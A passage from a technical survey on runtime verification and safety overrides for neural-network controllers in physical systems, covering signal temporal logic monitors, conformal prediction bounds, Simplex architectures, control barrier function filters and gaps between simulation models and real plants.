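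STL formulas in which every operator has a finite interval don't have this problem, because the verdict is certain after a fixed time. The time limits of nested operators add up, so the magnet's requirement takes up to 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds to decide. In the airliner's requirement, eventually[0,10] always (error ≤ 0.125 m/s), "always" has no end. Any larger error after the tenth second proves a violation, but no finite period of observation can prove that the climb-rate error will stay within the limit.

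### Noise, delay and missing measurements

Measurement errors widen the interval. If each margin in the example could be wrong by 1 metre, the interval after 3 seconds would be [2, 13] instead of [3, 12], and the verdict would not change. Errors of more than 3 metres would make it undecided again. Delay has a similar effect. If the reading of 13 metres is already 0.7 seconds old, the margin has had 2.7 seconds to fall by the end of the run, and the lower end is −0.5.

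A monitor's accuracy also depends on whether a measurement error is constant or changes between readings. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes earlier work by Finkbeiner and colleagues that treats the two kinds of error separately. If a monitor estimates closing speed from two distance readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, a constant offset cancels out, but independent errors of up to 0.5 metres in each reading can make the estimate wrong by up to 10 metres per second.

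The same paper points out that standard monitoring algorithms may return an inconclusive verdict even when the measurements are enough to decide it. Suppose the requirement is that the gap is at least 20 metres or at most 25, and the sensor reads 22 with an error of up to 5, so the gap lies between 17 and 27 metres. The robustness of the first condition lies in [−3, 7] and that of the second in [−2, 8]. Taking the maximum gives [−2, 8], which is inconclusive. But every possible gap meets at least one of the conditions, so the requirement is met. The algorithm fails to detect this because it evaluates each condition separately, without accounting for the fact that both refer to the same gap.

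Clocks also have errors, so *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) replaces each exact time with an interval. If a clock that may be off by 0.1 seconds shows that the magnet returned after 1.95 seconds, the monitor can't determine whether the magnet met the two-second deadline.

Sometimes the monitor can't measure a relevant quantity. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) gives an example in which an event the monitor can't observe must not occur in the first 20 time units. Without further knowledge, the monitor can never reach a verdict. An assumption about how the system behaves can make a verdict possible by ruling out some of the histories that fit the observations. The paper adds a separate verdict for observations that contradict the assumption. In the cruise-control example, a fall in the margin from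 14 to 8 metres within one second would break the assumed limit of 5 metres per second. The monitor should report this, because its earlier verdicts may have been wrong.

Missing values can also increase the memory a monitor needs. A monitor for a bounded requirement needs a fixed amount of memory when its inputs are exact, but when some are unknown, it may have to store a growing set of equations that relate the unknown values. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022) shows that this growth is unavoidable in general if the monitor must reach every verdict the evidence allows. Fixed memory is enough for requirements that use only true-or-false values or only linear arithmetic.

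### Forecasting a violation

An open verdict does not say how likely a violation is. A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of the run and warns if the forecast comes too close to a violation, ideally early enough for a fallback controller to recover the plant. Forecasts can be wrong, so the monitor needs a bound on their errors. Lindemann and colleagues obtain one with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any forecasting model:

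1. Collect k calibration runs that played no part in training the forecasting model.
2. Cut each run off at the current time, forecast the rest, and compute the robustness of the forecast, ρ̂, and of the actual run, ρ.
3. Record the score R = ρ̂ − ρ, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Sort the scores and let C be the p-th smallest, where p is (k + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up and δ is the acceptable probability of error.

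For a new run, the guarantee is

P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ

The monitor warns unless ρ̂ is greater than C. If C is 4 metres and the smallest forecast margin is 6 metres, the bound is 2 metres and the monitor does not warn. If the smallest forecast margin is 3 metres, the bound is −1 metre and the monitor warns, even though the forecast shows no violation.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and the new run come independently from the same distribution. The new score is then equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest score, and the new score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The method needs at least 19 runs for δ = 0.05 and 999 for δ = 0.001, because with fewer runs p exceeds k and C is infinite.

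#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guaranteed probability is an average over all runs and may not hold for the run in progress. For example, if it rains in 4 percent of runs, the monitor can meet its 95 percent guarantee even if its forecasts are too optimistic every time it rains.

A "safe" report can also be wrong with probability greater than δ. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee implies that at most 5 percent of all runs are reported "safe" and then violate the requirement. If the monitor reports "safe" in only 10 percent of runs, up to half of those reports could be wrong.

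#### Results on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose conventional controller has to avoid the ground. A recurrent network forecast the altitude for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 runs for calibration, with δ = 0.05, and 100 for testing. The bound held in 96 test runs, and no run that the monitor classified as safe violated the requirement.

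They also monitored two neural network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane, using 200 calibration runs for each. One controller had learned by imitation, and the other used a barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. For the limit on how far the car may stray from the centre of its lane, the monitor wrongly classified one of 100 runs as safe with the imitation controller and none with the other.

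A second version of the method bounds the forecast error of the state at every future step, then assumes the worst state within those bounds. It can show which part of a requirement is at risk and when, but it divides δ among all the steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, each step gets 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. There were far too few runs for the car, so Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct method for it.

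#### When conditions change after calibration

Engineers usually calibrate a monitor in a simulator or on past runs, so the actual plant may not match the calibration data. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the altitude in one simulated F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They wanted a bound that holds in 80 percent of runs. The ordinary bound held in fewer than that, while their corrected bound met the target.

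The correction needs a limit ε on how much the distribution can change. One measure of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the F-16 test ε was 0.142, so the corrected method set C at about the 94th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 80th. The method only works if ε is smaller than the acceptable error δ, so with δ at 5 percent it can't handle a change of 5 percent or more.

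Small physical changes can exceed that limit. In another simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a robot arm picks up a box from a random position in a square 20 centimetres wide. Moving the square by one centimetre along both axes changes the distribution of starting positions by almost 0.1. The distribution of forecast errors may change less, but measuring that change requires runs under the new conditions. Zhao and colleagues used 800 runs from each distribution, which may be hard to collect from a plant that has just started operating.

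*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a robot failure monitor that sets its alarm threshold using successful runs of known tasks. According to the paper, the limit on false alarms holds only approximately for unseen tasks. This calibration also gives no guarantee about missed failures, because the calibration runs contain no failures.

### Checking a certificate during operation

A monitor can also test whether a safety certificate is valid in the states the plant could soon reach. Henzinger and colleagues do this for barrier functions that are ReLU networks. Their monitor needs a plant model and the limits on the commands, but not access to the controller. At each step it computes a cone containing every state the plant could reach within a chosen look-ahead time. If the cone touches an unsafe region, the monitor finds the barrier's boundary inside the cone and checks the barrier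 conditions there. Each check covers one region in which the ReLU network is linear, so it reduces to a set of linear inequalities.

The monitor's test case was a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. Two small certificates had already passed full verification, which took 50 and 253 seconds, and the monitor raised no warnings about them in 323 runs. Verification of a third certificate, with eight layers of 16 neurons, ran out of time after two hours. With a look-ahead of 20 seconds, the monitor found violations of this certificate's conditions in 164 runs. The table shows the results for a certificate with 16 layers, which full verification had found to be invalid.

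| Look-ahead | Runs with a warning, out of 323 | Average time per step in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 6.5 ms |
| 8 s | 31 | 5.7 ms |
| 12 s | 68 | 6.5 ms |
| 16 s | 124 | 10.4 ms |
| 20 s | 181 | 8.9 ms |

A longer look-ahead finds more faults in the certificate, but a warning doesn't mean that the satellite would have become unsafe. The cone includes states the satellite could reach only if the controller issued different commands, so the satellite might never go near the faulty part. Henzinger and colleagues don't report how many of these satellites left the safe region, so the table doesn't show which warnings were useful and which were false alarms.

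The monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average in every test, well within the control period of 100 milliseconds. However, its guarantee holds only if every check finishes before the next observation. Checks near the boundary of the certified region can take longer because they involve more pieces of the network, and a late warning is most dangerous there. The monitor also relies on a model of the satellite's motion, so an error in that model can make the cone too small.

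### Monitoring from camera images

Many robots and cars cannot directly measure the quantities in their requirements and have to estimate them from images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate safety margins from images and used conformal prediction to turn each estimate into a lower bound. The monitor certifies a moment as safe if the bound is positive. Its requirements concern the recent past, such as "the front clearance has been sufficient for the last 0.4 seconds", so it does not forecast whether the system will remain safe.

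They evaluated it on 567 traffic scenarios from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The traffic was real, but the team drew the images as overhead views from recorded positions, so the test did not include glare, rain or dirty lenses. The table shows results for a target of 90 percent, as percentages of all moments unless stated otherwise. The weaker guarantee covers one randomly chosen moment per run, and the stronger one covers every moment of a run at once. The last three rows are requirements that Hoxha and colleagues call safety-critical, listed with their symbols.

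| Requirement over the last 0.4 s | Actually met | Certified, weaker guarantee | Share of violations certified as safe | Certified, stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front clearance | 100 | 96.9 | no violations | 64.1 |
| p_s | 96 | 85.0 | 31.9 | 52.0 |
| p_τ | 62 | 32.6 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| p_h | 40 | 21.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

For p_s, the monitor certified nearly a third of violations as safe. It still met its 90 percent guarantee because violations were rare, and these errors made up only about 1.3 percent of all moments. An engineer concerned about missed alarms therefore has to check the error rate among violations, which the guarantee does not limit.

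Under the stronger guarantee, the monitor certified no violations as safe, but it certified far fewer safe moments. For p_τ, the share of safe moments left uncertified rose from about half under the weaker guarantee to about 93 percent, so a car that braked at every uncertified moment could hardly drive.

The best design depends on how far back the requirement looks. The monitor in the table directly estimates the smallest margin over a past window. An alternative estimates only the current margin at each step, stores the results and takes their minimum. The current margin is easier to learn to estimate, but a longer window contains more estimates, any of which may be badly wrong. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the alternative needed a smaller error allowance than the direct monitor for a window that reached back one step (0.21 against 0.33), but a larger one for 16 steps (2.25 against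 0.56).

#### Requirements written with reference images

Some requirements, such as "the gripper is holding the object", are hard to express as a formula over positions and speeds. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets the engineer supply reference images instead. An encoder, a network already trained to process images, converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes usually get similar embeddings, so a condition counts as true if the current embedding is close enough to that of a reference image. The engineer then combines such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until".

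In one example, the gripper must stay empty, and the distance to the nearest reference image of an empty gripper may be at most 0.409. Over four steps the distance was 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last value exceeds the threshold, and the gripper had grasped the object at that step.

The monitor's threshold determines how it trades missed events against false reports. Kapoor and colleagues tested two thresholds on a simulated car that has to reach a goal. A threshold that balanced the two kinds of error detected 83 percent of the moments at which the car was at the goal, and 87 percent of its reports were correct. A threshold set by conformal prediction detected 93 percent of these moments, but only 79 percent of its reports were correct. This shift reduces missed alarms when the monitored condition is a danger, but when the condition is a goal, the monitor more often reports a success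 that hasn't happened, so an engineer may prefer the opposite bias.

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when the monitor checks constantly. At ten checks a second, a rate of 0.1 percent means 36 false alarms an hour.

The method also worked on real robot arms, though it was tested on only five recordings. It matched the correct labels 94 percent of the time and got the order of the steps right in four of the recordings. A small vision-language model from 2024 matched them 57 percent of the time, but it is a weak baseline by late 2026. In the fifth recording, different steps of the task had similar embeddings. The monitor can't distinguish two situations if the encoder represents them almost identically. If the controller uses the same encoder, it may confuse them too, so the monitor needs a different encoder or another kind of sensor to catch the mistake.

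## Overriding the controller when the monitor warns

A warning prevents an accident only if someone or something can still act on it. In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the unconscious pilot could not respond to the spoken warnings in the cockpit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A similar system can take over from a neural network.

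A warning can also come too late for any controller. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The override therefore has to happen while the plant can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of permitted states that the plant never leaves while the fallback controller is running. For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking b, the stopping distance is v²/(2b), so the car can recover if v² ≤ 2bd. With braking of 8 metres per second squared and 25 metres of road, it can recover at speeds up to 20 metres per second.

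### The Simplex design

The classic way to organise an override is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple fallback controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them. In each control period, the decision module does the following:

1. Read the state x and the command u that the learned controller proposes.
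2. Predict the next state x⁺ under that command.
3. If x⁺ is recoverable, send u to the plant.
4. Otherwise, send the fallback's command.

If x is recoverable, the next state is too. In step 3 the module checks this, and in step 4 it follows from the definition of a recoverable state. The same argument applies in every later period, so the plant stays safe whatever the network outputs. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for networks far too large for reachability tools and still holds after retraining. However, it assumes that the prediction in step 2 is correct.

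The module checks whether a command is safe to execute, rather than whether it is good. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains that it is often impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but that executing it is safe if the resulting state stays within the fallback's stability margin. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

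Zheng and colleagues point out that the fallback doesn't need to do the same job as the learned controller. A delivery drone's fallback might only be able to land the drone.

Engineers can find the recoverable states in advance, for example with a barrier function, or the module can test individual states during operation. To test a state, the module simulates the fallback from x⁺ and checks that the plant stays safe and ends in a small region already known to be safe, such as standing still. Simulation is practical for plants with many state variables, but model errors add up over a long run. With disturbances, one simulated run is not enough, so the module must compute a reachable set. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses reachable sets for autonomous vehicles. Its module switches to the fallback if the vehicle's reachable set overlaps an obstacle or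 another vehicle's reachable set.

### When the switch has to happen

Suppose a vehicle is closing on an obstacle at 4 metres per second, and the fallback loses a further 6 metres before the gap stops closing. The distance sensor may be wrong by 1 metre. It also takes 0.1 seconds for the fallback's command to take effect, which costs another 0.4 metres. The switch must therefore come at a measured margin of at least

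6 + 1 + 0.4 = 7.4 metres

If the monitor warns at 7 metres, the true margin may be only 6 metres. The delay would then reduce that to 5.6 metres, but the fallback needs 6.

A monitor that takes a reading only every 0.1 seconds needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of 7.4 metres, it might read 7.5 metres and not intervene, then read 7.1 metres, when it is too late. The vehicle can cover 0.4 metres between readings, so the threshold must rise to 7.8 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general rule, which shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the state's fastest rate of change and the length of a time step.

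The calculation also assumes that the speed stays at 4 metres per second during the delay. If the learned controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared in that time, the speed rises to 4.2 metres per second. Under constant braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so it increases from 6 to about 6.6 metres, and the switching threshold rises from 7.4 to about 8 metres. If the speed is instead a constant 8 metres per second during the delay, the same fallback needs 24 metres to stop and the threshold is 25.8 metres. A fixed threshold would trigger the switch too late at high speed or needlessly early at low speed, so the switching rule must depend on speed.

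### Safety filters

A safety filter, also called a shield, changes the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires, which is often less than replacing it entirely. When the controller chooses from a short list of commands, the shield can block the forbidden ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build such shields automatically from a temporal logic formula and a simplified model of the plant. The paper calls the need for this model the main drawback, but argues that it is unavoidable because a shield can't block unsafe commands without some information about when they are unsafe.

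Forces and speeds vary continuously, so a filter for them has to search for the nearest safe command. Suppose the plant moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u, and h is a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. At every step the filter solves

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over all permitted commands u

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where π(x) is the learned controller's command. The constraint is the continuous-time barrier inequality, with the rate of change of h written out so that the command u appears in it. It is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

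Take a robot that controls its velocity directly and is 2 metres from a wall. If h is the distance to the wall and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 2 metres per second. Suppose the network commands 3 metres per second forward and 1 sideways. The filter reduces the forward speed to 2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At 1 metre from the wall, the limit is 1 metre per second, so the robot slows down gradually and never touches the wall.

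A car controls its acceleration, which has no immediate effect on its distance from the wall, so h has to include the stopping distance. With h = 2bd − v², the constraint becomes

u ≤ −b + α·h/(2v)

If b is 1 metre per second squared, α is 1 per second, the wall is 2 metres away and the car is moving at 1 metre per second, then h is 3 and the car may still accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. When h reaches zero, the filter permits only full braking. A Simplex module would allow full acceleration until the last safe moment and then brake fully. In a simulation of this kind by Hobbs and colleagues, the filter intervened more gradually but kept the vehicle slightly further from the limit. They also recommend keeping a fallback controller in case the quadratic program has no solution, for instance after an unexpected disturbance pushes the plant out of the safe set.

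A filter can also prevent the plant from reaching its target. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a controller that always brings the plant to its target may no longer do so once a filter changes its commands. For example, if a robot's goal lies directly behind an obstacle, the filter can remove the forward motion and leave the robot stopped in front of the obstacle, where it satisfies "always avoid the obstacle" but never "eventually reach the goal". Simulations in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) show such unwanted resting points, which attract the plant from nearby states.

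### Two shields for an F-16 throttle

Beirami and Islam tested two shields on their PPO-trained throttle controller for a simulated F-16. They call the first a rule-based STL shield, but it only limits how fast the throttle can change and never evaluates the STL requirement. The second predicts the airspeed up to 0.6 seconds ahead and uses conformal prediction to allow for forecast errors. It then looks for a throttle setting that keeps the worst-case robustness positive. If there is none, it looks for the setting that makes the worst-case robustness as high as possible.

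Each entry in the table is the percentage of 20 runs in which the airspeed stayed within the tolerance for the whole final window.

| Conditions | Tolerance and final window | PPO alone | Rule-based shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5%, 10 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild stress | 4%, 8 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate stress | 3%, 6 s | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Strong stress | 2%, 5 s | 60 | 75 | 95 |

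Under strong stress, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 runs, the rule-based shield (a simple rate limiter) in 15 and PPO alone in 12. The conformal shield's improvement over PPO alone is unlikely to be luck, since chance would produce a gap that large in only about 2 percent of such comparisons. The evidence that it beats the rate limiter is weaker, since a gap of four runs or more would appear about 18 percent of the time if the two were equally good.

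The shields made the aircraft slower to respond. When the target speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second, PPO alone settled in 2.3 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for the rule-based shield and 6.3 for the conformal one. The final error was around 1.5 feet per second for all three.

The 95 percent is only a measured success rate, although Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee. They set the acceptable error probability for one-step forecasts at 30 percent and calibrated the bound under nominal conditions, so it may not hold under stress. The shield also has no set of recoverable states. It predicts 0.6 seconds ahead without checking that the engine can still correct the airspeed after that. The simulated plant has only two state variables, airspeed and engine lag.

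### Needless interventions and rapid switching

An override that acts too often can be as useless as one that acts too late, because people turn it off. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order.

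To decide what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers count an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. The switch can therefore come too early as well as too late. In the braking example, the allowance of 1.4 metres for sensor error and delay corresponds to 0.35 seconds, which would fit within such a limit, but the allowance needed for a much less accurate sensor would not.

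Other plants can also meet this standard. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that its module, tested on a simulated microgrid with a neural controller, switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. In one version of a pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), however, the override fired on 80.6 percent of steps. The system then behaved much like a conventional linear controller, so the learned controller added little. Engineers should therefore report how often an override acts as well as how often the plant stays safe.

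If the learned controller regains control as soon as the plant is safe, it may drive the plant straight back to the boundary and trigger the fallback again. This rapid switching can wear out motors and valves, and would be unpleasant for passengers. One solution is to use two thresholds, for example switching to the fallback at 7.4 metres and returning control only at 10 metres. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground threat.

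In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the network and retrains the network after it proposes an unsafe command. The return rule matters because switching is not inherently safe. One of Song and colleagues' hybrid controllers, which switched at random every second, was easier to falsify than the traditional controller it contained.

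### Controllers that come to rely on the filter

Safety filters can cause a similar back-and-forth motion, called chattering, if the network keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps stopping it. Training the network with the filter in place can reduce this. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO controllers to fly a small drone along a figure-eight that extends slightly beyond the permitted area. During training they filtered every command, penalised the network for each correction, and started runs only from states that the filter could keep safe.

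With the filter on, these controllers earned up to 7.3 percent more return in simulation than ones trained with none of these changes and no penalty for violations. Their commands also changed up to 75 percent less abruptly. On a real drone, the improvements were up to 20 and 35 percent, respectively. *FAITH* (2026) likewise found that performance drops when the network does not learn to work with its filter.

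However, a network trained this way may depend on the filter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, every controller violated the limits, including those trained with penalties. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers with different algorithms and overrides, and concluded that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence. An engineer can measure this dependence by testing the controller in simulation with the filter switched off.

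#### Training with a filter in order to remove it

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a filter during training so that the finished controller can run without one. The simulator executes the filtered command, and the network receives a penalty that grows with the violation of the barrier constraint and the size of the correction. They first tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a room with obstacles. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 random test rooms in which the robot succeeded.

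| Training method | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

The network trained with the filter alone did worse when the filter was removed than a network that had never had one. The filter had corrected its bad commands during training, so they were seldom discouraged. The penalty discourages them, and it accounts for most of the benefit here, since training with the penalty alone came within one percentage point of the combined method. Adding the filter to training helped more when the robot's motion was randomly disturbed. With no filter running, the combined method then succeeded in 91.7 percent of rooms, against 87.6 percent for the penalty alone.

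Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when following the velocity command would have caused a collision. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while a robot trained without their method caught its feet on them and stumbled.

Without the filter, nothing checks the network's commands. Removing it raised failures in the simulated rooms from 1 to 7.3 percent. The paper's safety theorem applies to commands that satisfy the barrier constraint, so it doesn't cover the unfiltered network. The theorem also describes a simplified robot that moves exactly as commanded, whereas the humanoid has to coordinate 12 leg joints to walk. The tests on the real robot are encouraging, but the paper doesn't report a failure rate for them.

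Engineers may have practical reasons to do without a filter. A humanoid robot has limited computing power, and its noisy estimates of its own state can mislead a filter. But these reasons don't make the network safe, so engineers still have to test or verify it like any other learned controller.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

A car's fallback can brake to a standstill, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback needs a pattern it can repeat safely, such as circling in clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar solution for a spacecraft near another. With the right velocity, it circles the other craft on an ellipse without using its engines. The ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, and one that is 1 km wide keeps the spacecraft at least 500 metres away. At the orbital rate from the docking benchmark, one circuit takes about 102 minutes. A small disturbance can push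 the spacecraft off this path, so the fallback still needs some fuel for corrections.

In some systems, stopping replaces one danger with another. A car that halts in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and withholding vancomycin leaves a patient's infection untreated. The fallback must then continue the task, perhaps less well than the learned controller, so it is harder to design and verify than one that only stops the system.

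Several dangers can also arise at once. An aircraft may need to avoid the ground, another aircraft and a no-fly zone. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first might pull up from the ground into the no-fly zone. A single system that considers all three can look for a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Verifying the fallback

The Simplex design requires engineers to verify the fallback and the decision module instead of the learned controller. Sha lists three things to verify: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple parts, the simple parts run on time, and they work correctly under the faults the designers assumed. This is usually easier than verifying the learned controller, because the fallback only has to be safe. The F-16's version of Auto GCAS, for instance, has one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at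 five times the force of gravity.

Even a simple fallback can be dangerous if its inputs are wrong. With a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its requirements therefore forbid it to act when a system it depends on has failed. If a learned controller's override followed a similar rule, the controller would have to run without it during such a failure, when dependence on the override would matter most.

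Some fallbacks are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. The fallback proposes a plan for bringing the plant to safety, and the decision module accepts the learned controller's next command only if it has checked that a safe plan is available afterward. If the fallback doesn't produce a safe plan, the plant follows the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

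A learned filter is another option for plants with many state variables, where deriving a barrier function by hand is difficult. With the filter from *FAITH*, PPO controllers achieved safety rates of 99.98 and 100 percent in two simulated environments. These rates are test results, whereas Black-Box Simplex provides a proof, which holds only if the checking software is correct and the plant model accurately predicts where each plan leads.

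## From the model to the physical plant

Simulations, proofs and safety filters all rely on a model of the plant, so their results hold for the plant itself only as far as the model matches it. A controller trained by reinforcement learning depends on the model twice, because engineers use a simulator both to train and to check it. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* that such a controller can overfit to the simulator's settings and then behave unsafely on a physical plant with different friction, mass or steering response.

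### One pendulum, two verdicts

Even a controller's timing can determine whether a plant meets its requirement. In one benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, a motor has to push a pendulum towards upright. The pendulum's angle from upright, θ, starts between 1 and 1.175 radians, and the pendulum may already be falling at up to 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 to 1 second, θ must stay between 0 and 1 radian. A network trained by behaviour cloning sets the motor's torque every 0.05 seconds.

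CROWN-Reach proved in 0.6 seconds that the pendulum meets this requirement, and CORA and JuliaReach each proved it in about 4 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation in 0.03 seconds. It models the network as reacting continuously, and in that model a pendulum that starts with the largest angle and speed is still outside the permitted range after half a second.

Both verdicts can be correct, because they concern different closed loops. Suppose a simpler plant has dynamics ẋ = u, the controller outputs u = −2x, and x starts at 1. If the controller acts continuously, x falls to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 after half a second. If it holds each command for 0.05 seconds, every period multiplies x by 0.9, and after ten periods x is 0.349. A requirement that x be at most 0.36 after half a second therefore holds with sample-and-hold and fails without it. The controller computed the held command when x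 was larger, so the command is slightly too strong for the current state, which in this case makes x fall faster. Something similar may happen with the pendulum.

The three proofs apply to a machine that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. They no longer apply if an engineer installs a faster computer and shortens the control period, which most people would consider an improvement. With a short enough period, the pendulum behaves almost as it would under immrax's assumptions and violates its requirement.

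### Late commands, weak motors and rounded numbers

In the simpler plant, the loop becomes unstable at control periods above 1 second. A period of 1.1 seconds, for example, multiplies x by 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 each time, so the plant swings from side to side with growing amplitude. If every command also arrives one period late, the limit falls to 0.5 seconds. A proof that leaves out the delay therefore gives little assurance about a machine with slow computation or communication. Su, Robinson and colleagues identify delay as a cause of unsafe behaviour in systems controlled by deep reinforcement learning, and propose a formal method for designing the switch between a learned controller and an alternative in real time.

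A model may omit an actuator's limits. In the pendulum benchmark, gravity accelerates the pendulum away from upright at about 1.8 radians per second squared. To bring the pendulum from the worst starting state to 1 radian in half a second, the motor has to overcome gravity and produce an average net acceleration of about 2.2 radians per second squared toward upright. This takes a torque of about 0.5 in the benchmark's units. A motor limited to 0.4 would leave the pendulum at about 1.1 radians after half a second, whatever torque the network commanded.

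An actuator can also carry out a command differently from how the simulator models it. DIII-D in San Diego is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a hot plasma for fusion research. Its heating beams approximate intermediate power levels by switching on and off rapidly. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, allow about 10 milliseconds for the average power to match the command. A simulator that applies the commanded power immediately and smoothly leaves out both the switching and the delay.

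Number formats matter because a controller's computer only approximates real numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, eˣ exceeds the largest available number when x is above about 88.7, so a program that computes e¹⁰⁰ and then takes its natural logarithm returns infinity instead of 100. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues had to guard against such overflows when they converted a network that predicts plasma instabilities into code for the tokamak.

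Engineers may also round a network's weights to save memory. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the computer stores each one in 8 bits, rounding changes a weight by up to about 0.004. For a neuron with 64 inputs, each between −1 and 1, these errors can change the weighted sum by up to about 0.25. A proof for the original network does not cover the rounded one, so engineers should verify the version that will run on the machine and include a bound on its rounding errors.

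### Proofs that allow for wrong measurements

Some proofs allow for sensing errors explicitly. Lin and colleagues assume that the controller receives the true state plus any sequence of errors within given limits, including the most harmful one. In their aircraft example, a neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line. A simple formula then steers the plane, which moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the line for 20 seconds.

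Lin and colleagues chose the error limits by running the network on test images from a flight simulator. They proved the plane safe with limits wide enough to cover 99.68 percent of the observed errors. When the limits covered 99.7 percent, the controller was no longer safe with its original two gains, but it was safe with other settings.

The 99.68 percent is the share of images with errors within the limits, not the share of safe runs. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, about 47 percent of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the limits. Most of these runs might still end safely, but the proof doesn't cover them. Real images may also produce larger errors than simulated ones, for example when the runway is wet.

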